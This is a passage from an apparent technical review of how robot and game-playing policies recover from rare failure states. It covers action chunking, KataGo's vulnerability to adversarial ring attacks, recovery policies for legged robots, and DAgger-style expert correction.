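| Tool hang | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 52.8% | 42.0% |
| Open cabinet | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 23.3% | 74.4% |
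| Turn on faucet | 1.0% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 14.2% | 84.5% |

Over 24 steps, no task had more than 5.5 percent of states in the shrinking group, and at least two thirds were unresolved in every task. The share in the growing group depended heavily on how many steps were fitted. In the cabinet task, it rose from 3 to 74 percent when Goyal fitted only the first eight steps of the same runs, because the two copies separated quickly at first and then leveled off. This pattern matches neither the sustained exponential growth in the lower bound nor the steady shrinkage that the guarantee for chunks assumes.

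In the ten tasks with a trained policy, Goyal found only 3 to 88 states per task where the separation clearly shrank under replanning, compared with hundreds where it did not. Almost no states had errors that grew without replanning and shrank with it. Replanning often changed a state's classification from growing to unresolved, so it slowed the growth without clearly reversing it. The policies trained for individual tasks learned only from expert demonstrations, with no examples of recovery. Goyal suggests training on disturbed states but did not test this.

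The unresolved states, most of which had rates close to zero, limit what one can conclude. When the measured change over 24 steps was large enough to count, the repetitions were enough to determine its direction at least 90 percent of the time. A rate near zero may be harmless, since a hand that stays two millimeters off can still grasp a cup, but it may also prevent an insertion. The results also depend on the threshold. When Goyal required a change by a factor of only 1.5, the share of states with shrinking errors reached 12.5 percent in one set, and the share with growing errors reached 47 percent in another. If a command specifies a movement from the hand's present position, an error in that command would remain as an offset, which might explain some of the near-zero rates.

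The measurements also provide little evidence about success, because they track how far two runs separate. A policy that reaches the goal by another route can count as amplifying an error from which it recovered. Each test also adds only one error, whereas a real policy makes new ones at every step. Still, a robot's observations appear to contain some of the information it would need to judge its situation. A network that received only camera images and the robot's readings of its own joints and hand could partly distinguish states where errors grow from states where they shrink when the robot did not replan. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly between 63 and 94 percent of the time in the tasks with enough examples. It was less consistent at predicting error growth with replanning, which also depends on how the policy reacts.

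### Why chunks help

If robots seldom shrink errors during a chunk, something else must help explain why chunking works. The usual explanation is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own deviations. A run of 200 steps in chunks of ten has only 20 decisions. Others hold that chunks preserve the smooth, connected movements of human demonstrators, or that predicting many actions forces the network to learn a better internal representation of the scene.

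Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested the first explanation against their own, which is that chunks compensate for missing memory. A person who pauses for a second before inserting a part knows how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of it. The policy may keep pausing or repeat the same alignment movement until time runs out. Committing to a longer sequence of actions gets it past the point where the frames are ambiguous.

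To separate the two explanations, they trained diffusion policies to pick up a table leg and screw it into a tabletop in simulation. The policies always predicted 15 actions but executed between 1 and 15 of them before taking a new observation. One scripted expert chose its actions from the two latest frames, while another also followed hidden plans, including pauses of up to 16 steps. Policies trained on the first expert generally did best when they executed one action per observation. Policies trained on the second expert, like those trained on human demonstrations, did best when they executed an intermediate number. In three other tasks, replacing human demonstrators with an expert that needed no memory also moved the best number to one or close to it.

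Zeng and colleagues then tried to remove compounding error directly, using a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over during failed runs and the learner trains on the corrections. If long chunks help mainly by limiting compounding error, this training should help most with short chunks, where that error is worst. For each of five chunk lengths, they started with 200 demonstrations and ran three rounds of 40 corrections. The best chunk length became slightly shorter with the expert that had no hidden plans and did not change noticeably with the expert that had them. The corrections fixed missed insertions and failed screwing movements but did not stop the policy from endlessly repeating alignment. This is expected if the policy lacked memory, because corrections from an expert with hidden plans contain the same ambiguity.

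With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the simpler expert did best with chunks of four actions. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, more data made little difference to the best chunk length. Compounding error therefore seems to matter most when demonstrations are scarce. However, the correction and data experiments covered only one task and measured overall success, so they don't show how well the policies recover from a rare disturbance.

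Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, reached a partly similar answer by another method. They used a *delayed policy*, which picks a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. This policy makes as many decisions as one without chunks and doesn't commit to a connected sequence of actions. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, it matched or exceeded the chunked policy's average success. It should have done worse if chunks worked by reducing the number of decisions or preserving connected movement.

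Two effects help explain why a delay is useful. People respond to what they saw a moment ago, and in these data the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did. A delayed policy also reacts later to its own recent errors, which reduces compounding. In some settings delay did not account for the whole benefit of chunking, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like averaging over several models, since a policy that predicts ten actions has learned to act from observations of ten different ages. When they used such a policy with a randomly varying delay instead of executing its chunks, it matched normal chunking in all their simulated and real tasks.

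Both studies found that memory or delay in human behavior accounts for much of the benefit, and neither dismissed compounding error. However, Zhang and colleagues found that long chunks still helped in a tool-hanging task with a deterministic expert that used only the visible state. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small, or that discarding the expert's many failed runs made the remaining ones depend on hidden information, but they tested neither idea. Zhang and colleagues also show theoretically that chunks can prevent runaway errors in a stable system. In the common robot tasks, with a few hundred demonstrations, the memory explanation has stronger experimental support.

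Which explanation is right matters for recovery because a robot can't respond to a failure until the current chunk ends. A car at 30 meters per second would travel 15 meters during a half-second chunk. If chunks mainly make up for missing memory, a policy that sees more past frames could do without them and react sooner. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden plans, Zeng and colleagues' best policies saw 12 to 20 past frames, executed fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs. The best policy with two frames needed chunks of six actions and succeeded in 90.6 percent. With only 200 of these demonstrations, the long-memory policies still did poorly with such short chunks. A longer history can be unfamiliar in more ways, and learning to use it takes more data.

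### Handing a failing run to another policy

The measurements of error growth don't show whether a policy fails because it can no longer recover or because it handles a recoverable state badly. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by comparing two policies from the same starting points. Its method, DARP, keeps the demonstrations available while the robot acts. For each new state, DARP looks up the most similar recorded states and predicts an action from each, using the recorded action and the difference between the two states. It then combines the predictions, in the simplest version by averaging them. DARP learns from the same demonstrations as behavior cloning and needs no corrections from an expert.

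Pfeifer and colleagues let a behavior cloning policy run in a simulation where they knew it would fail. Every ten steps, they copied the simulation and let another policy, DARP, continue from the copy. In a task that required stacking one cube on another, DARP could still reach a high score if it took over during roughly the first half of the failing run. With a one-legged hopping robot, it could still reach a high score if it took over before about 80 percent of the run had passed. The behavior cloning policy was therefore already going to fail while its state was still recoverable, and the demonstrations contained enough information for another policy to recover.

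A related analysis of six pairs of runs suggests why DARP succeeded in each pair while behavior cloning failed. At the step where their rewards began to differ, the state was less likely than 99 percent of training states. But it differed from its recorded neighbors in a familiar way, so DARP could treat it as a small change to a known state. This approach is limited because the demonstrations may contain no useful neighbors for states such as a dropped cube or a fallen robot.

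The takeover test covered only two tasks, and its late failures may be partly due to a lack of time rather than an inability to recover. The test also does not show that DARP's design was the reason for the recoveries. A second behavior cloning network, trained from a different random start, might also have recovered from some of those states simply because it would not repeat the first network's mistake.

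## Why reinforcement learning also sees few failure states

Reinforcement learning provides the on-policy data that behavior cloning lacks. A lane-keeping network that starts by steering randomly will leave its lane thousands of times in the simulator, so it can learn to return from a meter off center without recordings of a person doing it.

This advantage fades as the network improves. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements such as backflips, uses a standard formula for the *policy gradient*, the direction in which training adjusts the policy:

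gradient = average of [∇ log π(a|s) × A]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the adjustment that makes this action more likely. The advantage A is the reward collected from that point on, minus the reward the policy collects from that state on average, so actions that turn out better than usual become more likely. The update is averaged over the states that the current policy visits, so each state's weight is proportional to how often the policy reaches it.

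Suppose the car leaves its lane in 1 of every 100 training runs, or *episodes*. A million episodes then contain 10,000 failures. If better driving lowers the rate to 1 in 100,000, they contain only 10. The policy has to find a good response by trial and error. If it recovers from 1 failure in 20, 10,000 failures include about 500 successful recoveries to learn from, but 10 failures have a 60 percent chance of including none. The 10 failures may also have different causes, such as ice, a burst tire and a blurred camera.

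This low weight is correct if the goal is to maximize average reward, because better recovery from such rare failures hardly changes the average. An engineer who cares more about these failures can raise the penalty for leaving the lane. But ten failures are still only ten samples, and the larger penalty makes the updates noisier.

### What narrows the coverage further

Many training setups start every episode in the same state. *DeepMimic* explains why this makes a backflip hard to learn. A character that always starts on its feet has to master the jump before it can practice the landing, and until it can land, jumping earns less reward than standing still. *DeepMimic* therefore starts each episode at a random point in the recorded movement, so the character sometimes begins in midair. But these starting states all come from a successful backflip, so they cover more of the normal movement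 without adding failure states.

*DeepMimic* also ended an episode as soon as a part such as the torso or head touched the ground, and the character received no reward for the remaining time. This *early termination* is common in training for walking robots. It helps because the policy falls constantly at the start of training. Without early termination, most of the early data would show a character struggling on the ground, and the network would devote much of its capacity to states that have little to do with a backflip. Early termination still leaves the stumbles before a fall in the data, so the policy can become good at keeping its balance, but it gets no practice in standing up again.

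A policy can also forget how to recover as failures become rare in its training data. With 1,000 episodes per update, a failure rate of 1 in 100 gives about ten failures per update, but at 1 in 100,000, only about one update in a hundred contains any. The other 99 adjust the same network to improve ordinary driving and can damage its recovery behavior with almost no effect on the reward. Some algorithms store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly, which delays the forgetting until newer data replace the old failures.

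### Starting trained agents in unfamiliar states

An ordinary test starts the agent where its training episodes started, so it mostly revisits familiar states. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) started trained agents from other states in Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by traversing the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The agent could have reached some of these states but normally would not. To produce them, they let a human or another trained agent play the first part of the game, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. They also built their own version of the game to create states that no sequence of moves could produce, for example by moving one enemy a short way along its path or marking a few segments as already traversed.

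In one example, one extra traversed segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, although it brought the agent closer to completing the level. After changes like this, or when it started in a new place, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. The changed games were still playable. Agents trained on them reached 74 to 94 percent of the ordinary score for four of the five kinds of change, but only 14 percent when enemies were removed. The original agent also consistently overestimated how much reward it would collect from unfamiliar states.

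Longer training did not help. Agents saved before training finished scored lower in the ordinary game but coped slightly better with the changes. One would expect this if further training narrows the range of states a policy handles well, but the experiments covered only one game and one family of algorithms.

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran a larger test with simulated walking robots. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four algorithms. From each agent they recorded 200 runs, kept the 100 with the highest reward and picked five states from each. Another agent then took control in those states and had to continue for 500 steps without falling. The original agents almost always stayed up from the same states, so an unrecoverable starting position could not explain a fall.

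The table shows the share of runs that ended in a fall for two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC. In each case, the agent that took over had learned with the same algorithm on the same robot as the agent it replaced, and differed only in its random starting point.

| Simulated robot | PPO, original agent | PPO, after takeover | SAC, original agent | SAC, after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
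| Walker (two legs) | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

SAC rewards the agent for varying its actions during training, which probably explains its lower failure rates. The ant did well under every algorithm because a four-legged robot seldom falls over. Two variants of PPO designed to withstand errors in the agent's observations did little better than ordinary PPO overall, and worse on the walker.

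Lan and colleagues observed that each humanoid agent held its upper body in its own posture and balanced around it. An agent that took over from another had to change the posture and often fell while doing so. A map of the visited states showed almost no overlap between agents, even those trained with the same algorithm. Each agent had apparently learned one way to run and had little practice with any other.

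These percentages don't measure recovery from failure, because the starting states came from the middle of successful runs. Most real failure states are probably harder. However, a robot's own failures develop from its own states, so they may be closer to the states it trained on than another runner's posture at full speed, which it would rarely encounter.

The test also showed that the estimate of future reward that SAC learns contains some information about whether an agent is likely to fail. For humanoids that took over from other SAC agents, the estimate averaged 305 in states where they went on to succeed and 103 where they fell, compared with about 590 in their own usual states. The ranges overlapped widely, so an alarm based on this estimate would make many mistakes. The lower estimates are compatible with the overestimates in Amidar, because an estimate can drop in an unfamiliar state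 and still be too high.

### Superhuman Go programs and rare positions

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a policy can be extremely strong on average and still fail in rare states. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by *self-play* (playing games against itself), so it trains mainly on positions that its own play leads to.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 percent of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 continuations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. With ten million continuations per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Yet the opponent loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which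 the opponent then surrounds and captures. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post about the result, that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. Players judge whether a group of stones is safe by counting its liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu suspected that the network adds up liberties by passing a running total from each stone to its neighbors. That works for a group shaped like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel all the way around and include the same liberties again. This method would be right in more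 than 99.9 percent of games, so self-play would produce few errors from which the network could learn a better one. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this was broadly the explanation.

The explanation based on neighboring points now looks less likely. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that isn't limited to passing information between neighboring points, and it had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play itself is responsible, so the scarcity of examples remains a plausible cause.

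KataGo's chance of entering a dangerous state, p, was tiny as long as it played itself. The adversary raised p to nearly 1. KataGo's chance of recovering from such a state, r, had always been low, so it lost almost every game against the adversary.

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has started a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings already on the board, at first 0.08 percent and later a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original attack, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defense. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The table shows how often an attacker beat each defended program after further training against it.

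| Defense | Continuations examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses made attacks harder, but none removed the weakness. After the nine rounds, a separate attacker trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, in variants that look almost the same to a human. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this work, KataGo's developer explained that rings can differ in size, in the stones inside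 them and in many other respects, and that the network doesn't generalize well from one combination to another. An attacker stops searching once it has found one or two combinations that work.

Another attack, which used no ring, relied on the *superko* rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position. KataGo gave away two stones in a shape where it could normally capture one back, but the rule blocked the recapture. The rule almost never affects the best move, and the network had evidently learned to ignore it. Although the network receives the rule as an input, the developer found that its predictions for these positions stayed the same whichever version of the rule was in force.

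### Practicing from failure states

The most direct remedy is to start some episodes in states that training would otherwise rarely reach. If 1 in 10 episodes starts with the car out of its lane, a million episodes give the policy 100,000 chances to practice returning to it, even if the car rarely leaves its lane in the other episodes.

Even crude variation in how training episodes begin helps. When Witty and colleagues began each episode with 50 random actions, the agent's reward nearly doubled in tests from human starts and in tests with every kind of change to the game. Random actions are easy to add, but they reach only states near the usual start.

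Lan and colleagues first tried starting some of an agent's episodes in states recorded from other agents. With states from 16 other agents, the SAC humanoid's failure rate after taking over from an unfamiliar SAC agent fell from 38 to 13 percent. States from only one other agent raised it to 56 percent, perhaps because the learner adapted too closely to that agent's way of running. Training 16 extra agents is expensive, so Lan and colleagues then used the learner's own past. Their method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, works in three steps:

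1. It stores states from which the agent collected a high reward over the next 50 steps, since these were evidently manageable.
2. For some of the new episodes, it draws several stored states at random, usually five.
3. It starts the episode from the one where the agent now expects the least reward.

This lowered the failure rate to 6 percent with the same total amount of practice and no loss in the ordinary test. Drawing a single stored state at random lowered it only to 20 percent, so much of the benefit came from choosing states where the agent expected to do poorly. The agent had once done well from those states, which suggests it had lost some of its earlier skill, although Lan and colleagues did not directly compare old and new versions of the agent. The method can't supply states the agent never visited. When the humanoid took over from agents trained with one of the PPO variants,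 whose states were apparently the least familiar, it still failed in 25 percent of runs, down from 84 percent.

All these methods require a way to put the system into a chosen state. A simulator can do this instantly, but with a physical robot, someone has to arrange the scene each time. A person or program also has to judge which states are recoverable, because practice in the others is wasted.

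Starting more episodes in failure states also changes what the policy optimizes. *Importance weighting* can correct for this by multiplying each episode's update by the natural frequency of that type of episode divided by its frequency in training. If failures naturally occur in 1 of 100,000 episodes and training raises this to 1 in 10, each failure gets a weight of 0.0001 and each ordinary episode a weight of about 1.1. The average update is then the same as before, but over a million episodes its failure part comes from 100,000 examples instead of 10, which makes the random error in that part about 100 times smaller.

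The corrected failures still have a combined weight of only ten episodes, so the push toward better recovery is more accurate but no stronger. Leaving out the correction makes the push stronger but may worsen ordinary performance. For example, a car that trains on accidents a tenth of the time might drive too timidly. In their nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues had the defender play 18 percent of its games against the attacker, and accepted that the defender might become weaker at normal Go.

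Training can also repeat rare events from the replay buffer more often, but only events the agent has encountered. The Amidar agents used *prioritized replay*, which favors experiences that the network predicted badly, and they were still brittle.

### Training a separate policy for recovery

Another approach trains a separate recovery policy only on failure states. Examples of ordinary driving therefore can't outnumber those states in its training data or overwrite what it has learned.

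Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019) did this for ANYmal, a dog-sized four-legged robot, in *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The walking policy's episodes ended at a fall, as in *DeepMimic*. For the policy that turned the robot upright, each episode started after the simulator had dropped the robot from half a meter with its legs in random positions, and ended only at a time limit. A third policy stood the robot up from a sitting position, and a fourth network chose which of the three to use at each moment. A single policy they had trained for several tasks slipped often and adopted overly cautious postures.

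The real robot got up in more than 97 percent of over 100 trials, usually within five seconds. This required better state estimation as well as better actions. ANYmal's usual software estimates the robot's position partly from the feet touching the ground, so its estimates drift when the robot is on its back. Lee and colleagues trained another network to estimate the body's height from its orientation and joint angles.

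ANYmal's recovery policies usually act after a fall, but the one in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) takes over before anything has gone wrong. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and a separate network estimates the risk that it will lead to a violation, such as toppling a block or hitting a wall. If the risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy, which is trained only to lower that risk, acts instead. In simulation, Recovery RL's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the best of five earlier methods, and it was 3 times better on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

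The method needs examples of violations before training starts, and it did much worse without them. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these examples deliberately, for instance by steering toward the nearest obstacle. In the block task they used 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good results. In most tasks, when violations still occurred, the recovery policy was already in control. The risk estimate had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the robot could call a human when the recovery policy takes over, but this only helps if the human has time to act.

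Recent work on humanoid robots shows how far such specialized training has come:

- *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) enabled a Unitree G1 to stand up from its back or its front on six kinds of terrain. The manufacturer's hand-designed controller worked only from the back and on flat ground.
- *HiFAR* (2025) reports success in all 40 trials on a real robot, half from the back and half from the front. Forty successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7 percent.
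- Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ROOF*, tested a G1 that had fallen under tables and other obstacles, where it must first get clear before it can rise. It succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts, or 63 percent, in seven scenes that included furniture it had not encountered in training.

Recovery policies thus also have states they rarely encounter in training. A policy may have trained on ten thousand attempts to stand up on open floor and none under a table.

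Dividing the work also creates a handover, which can fail separately. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned to brace itself during a fall to reduce damage. In the real-robot test, a researcher pushed the robot while it was walking in place, and the team switched to the falling policy at the same moment. The robot braced itself successfully, but it did not have to detect the fall.

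### Searching for failures with an adversary

All of these remedies require someone to know which failure states to practice. An adversary can search for these states automatically, as the attackers did in Go. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies the idea to language models by training an attacker and several defenders together. The defender resumes from the point where the attacker has prepared an attack, so in effect its episode starts in a failure state that the attacker has found. Defenders trained against an improving attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

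The search for weaknesses often takes most of the computation. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attacker needed 18 times as much computation as the defender, because patching a known weakness is much easier than finding the next one. Letting two agents compete does not replace a dedicated search. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned the video game Street Fighter through competitive training, but newly trained opponents beat it in 96 percent of fights on one side and 91 percent on the other.

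An adversary's actions also need limits. In Go, the rules ensure that every position it creates could occur in a real game. In a driving simulator, an adversary that controls the other cars can produce collisions that no driver could avoid, and the policy would learn nothing about recovery from practicing those.

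## Collecting expert corrections in the states the learner reaches

A reinforcement learner has to find a good response to a failure by trial and error, which takes many failures. An expert who already knows the response can supply it directly, but someone first has to find the states where the learner needs it. *DAgger* (dataset aggregation) finds them by letting the learner act, then records what the expert would have done in each state the learner reached. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011, in the paper that restated the quadratic bound.

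### The algorithm

DAgger works in rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy as the first learner.
2. In round i, build a mixed policy that takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ at each step and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Run the mixed policy for T steps, as many times as the budget allows.
4. For every state these runs reached, record the action the expert would take there, regardless of what the mixed policy did.
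5. Add these pairs of state and action to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next learner on all of D by ordinary supervised learning, and go back to step 2.
7. After N rounds, return the learner that did best in validation.

The mixing parameter β controls how often the expert acts in place of the learner. Setting it to 1 in the first round makes that round an ordinary set of demonstrations, so no starting policy is needed. In later rounds, a β above zero keeps a weak learner from spending most of its runs in states that a better one would never reach. Even a small β changes the data considerably, because a single expert action can alter the rest of a run. With T = 200 and β = 0.01, the expert acts at least once in 87 percent of runs. The proof therefore requires the average β to go to zero as rounds accumulate, and its bound on the difference between the mixed policy's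 states and the learner's own is informative only when β is below 1/T. For T = 200, a schedule that starts at 1 and halves β every round falls below that threshold in round nine. The simplest version sets β to 1 in the first round and 0 afterward, and Ross and colleagues report that it often works best.

DAgger pools the data from all rounds because the states in each round depend on the learner that produced them. Suppose the first learner drifts toward the lane line, so the second round contains many corrections from there. The next learner trains on them, stays near the center, and produces a third round with hardly any such corrections. A learner trained on the third round alone could lose the ability to recover and start drifting again.

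### The no-regret argument

Pooling also makes the guarantee possible. The proof treats training as a game in which the learner commits to a policy in each round and then incurs a loss equal to that policy's average error on the round's states. *Regret* is the learner's average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the same states. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, even when the states change unpredictably from round to round. For suitable error measures, choosing the policy in each round that would have done best on all earlier rounds together is a no-regret algorithm, and DAgger does this when it trains on the pooled data.

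When β is zero, the states in each round come from the policy the learner chose for that round. The average loss is therefore the average of each policy's error on its own states, which behavior cloning does not control. Suppose the best single policy has an error of 0.001 on the pooled data and the average regret has fallen to 0.0005. The average loss is then 0.0015, so DAgger has produced at least one policy with an error rate of at most 0.0015 in the states it reaches itself.

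The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last, so the algorithm ends with a validation step to select it. The guarantee also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward around a single lowest point. This holds for regularized linear controllers but generally not for deep networks. The required number of rounds grows nearly in proportion to T, and with limited data the basic analysis requires a total number of runs that grows with T², though the experiments needed far fewer.

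The guarantee is also limited by the best policy the learner can represent. The pooled data contain ordinary driving and every odd position that the earlier learners got into, and a small network may be unable to fit all of it. Even the best single policy then has a high error, and further rounds can't push the guaranteed error below it.

### The recoverability constant

A low error rate on the learner's own states leads to a bound, linear in the run length T, on how much the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's. The derivation considers runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, so the expert controls the whole run when t = 0 and the learner does when t = T. Adding up the changes in expected cost as t increases from 0 to T, one step at a time, gives the difference between the two costs.

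Each move changes a single decision. In both cases, the learner drives until that step and the expert drives after it, so the decision is made in a state that the learner reaches. The cost can change only if the learner's action at that step differs from the expert's. Let the *recoverability constant* u be the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterward. In the states it reaches, the learner's action differs from the expert's with average probability ε, so over all T moves, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

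With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, DAgger's bound is 1 if a mistake never adds more than five bad steps, compared with 40 for behavior cloning. The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because its ε is measured on the learner's own states, where a low error rate is harder to achieve than on the expert's.

The constant u is small when the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps. If the effect of a wrong action shrinks by a tenth at every step under the expert's control, u is on the order of 10 however long the run is. A lane-keeping car on an empty, wide road roughly fits this case, since a person who takes over when the car is a meter off center can steer it back to the middle within a few seconds.

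If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T. In the earlier example with three states, where a wrong first decision leads to a bad state for the rest of the run, u is about 200 and the bound is 40 again. Labels from the bad state don't help if no action leads out of it. The learner can improve only its first decision, and ordinary demonstrations contain as many examples of that decision as DAgger's runs do.

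Most real tasks mix the two cases. Because u is a maximum over all the states the learner reaches, a single stretch of road beside a cliff can raise it to nearly T even if almost every steering error is harmless. The bound is then too pessimistic about the rest of the road. Near the cliff, corrections can still be valuable in the last second before the car goes over the edge, but not after it falls. A small u means that the expert can recover after an error, but the learner benefits only to the extent that it has learned to copy the expert in the states that follow.

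### Karts and obstacles

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A kart that leaves the track falls, and the game then puts it back in the middle of the track. The learner was a linear controller that received images of 25 by 19 pixels and steered five times a second. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 labeled frames.

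More expert laps did not reduce the number of falls under behavior cloning. The laps were all very similar and showed almost nothing about how to return from the edge. The policy trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and stopped falling after 15. SMILe, an older method that also collects labels in the learner's states but returns a random mixture of all its policies, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds, partly because some policies in the mixture were bad. The methods used the same small controller, which had no neural network, and about 15,000 labels, so the difference came from which states the labels covered and how the method combined them.

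In the second experiment, the learner played randomly generated stages of Super Mario Bros., and the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of every action. Here, too, behavior cloning stopped improving as the expert data grew. Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its data had no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labeled those states with the actions that would free Mario.

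DAgger's learner covered an average of 2,980 units of distance in stages about 4,250 long when the expert controlled Mario only in the first round, and 3,030 when β, the expert's share of control, halved every round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions freed Mario when he was stuck at an obstacle, so the run collected more varied states instead of hundreds of copies of the same one. When β fell by only a tenth per round, the learner improved much more slowly and was still improving after 20 rounds. SEARN, another older method, was unstable when it replaced its whole policy every round.

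The benefit was smaller in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words letter by letter. In this task, the learner's output affects only one of its inputs, the previous letter. Ordinary supervised training got 83.6 percent of letters correct, and DAgger got 85.5 percent.

### Letting a human take over

Most of the difficulties of using DAgger with a person and a real machine did not show up in the video game experiments. The person has to supply the correct steering while the learner controls the car. If the car drifts right, the person turns the wheel left, but the car doesn't respond. The person naturally turns the wheel further, so the recorded label is a larger correction than the car needed. Labeling still frames afterward avoids this but removes the sense of speed and timing. Neither problem arises when the expert is a planning program.

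A poor policy can also do damage while it is being run to collect data. A fall in the game is harmless, but the first few rounds on a real road could end in a crash. The method also takes a lot of expert time. Fifteen laps of 1,000 frames at five frames a second require 50 minutes of uninterrupted attention, for one track and a very simple controller. Once the learner is good, its runs contain few failures, so the expert spends nearly all of that time confirming ordinary driving.

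*HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a person take control during labeling. The person watches the learner drive, takes over when it is about to go wrong, and hands back control afterward. The person's actions become training data, and only the takeovers need labels. These labels reflect natural driving because the controls respond normally during a takeover. The person can usually step in before a crash.

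The person still has to watch everything, and taking over takes time. At 30 meters per second, a car travels 30 meters in the one second a driver takes to react. The driver's caution also limits the data. If the safety driver always steps in half a meter off center, the log contains no examples from a meter off center, so the learner has nothing to copy if it drifts that far when nobody steps in. DAgger's guarantee also fits less well, because it assumes expert labels for all the states the learner reaches, including those just before the takeover, where the mistake began.

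In simulation, a researcher can choose the moment of takeover after a run has failed. In the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues marked by hand the step in each failed run where an expert should have intervened, then reset the simulator to that step to collect the correction. This removes the delay from the expert's reaction time, but it only works when the environment can be reset to an earlier state.

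Selective querying methods, such as ThriftyDAgger, reduce the time an expert spends watching. The system monitors itself and calls the expert only when an estimate of uncertainty or risk is high, so one person can supervise several robots. However, this misses mistakes the system makes confidently. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed high until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, so a call for help based on that estimate would have come too late.

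Both methods can collect corrections only for failures that occur in the learner's runs. If a car enters a certain dangerous state once in 100,000 drives, a human supervisor or an automatic alarm can respond to it only that often. The alternative is to create the states deliberately, for instance by adding noise to the expert's driving or displacing recorded examples.

### What to demonstrate during a takeover

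Recent work on robot arms has made corrections a regular stage of training. Four projects from 2025 and 2026 all raised success rates, but none measured success from failure states withheld from training. They therefore provide only indirect evidence on whether the gains extend to new kinds of failure.

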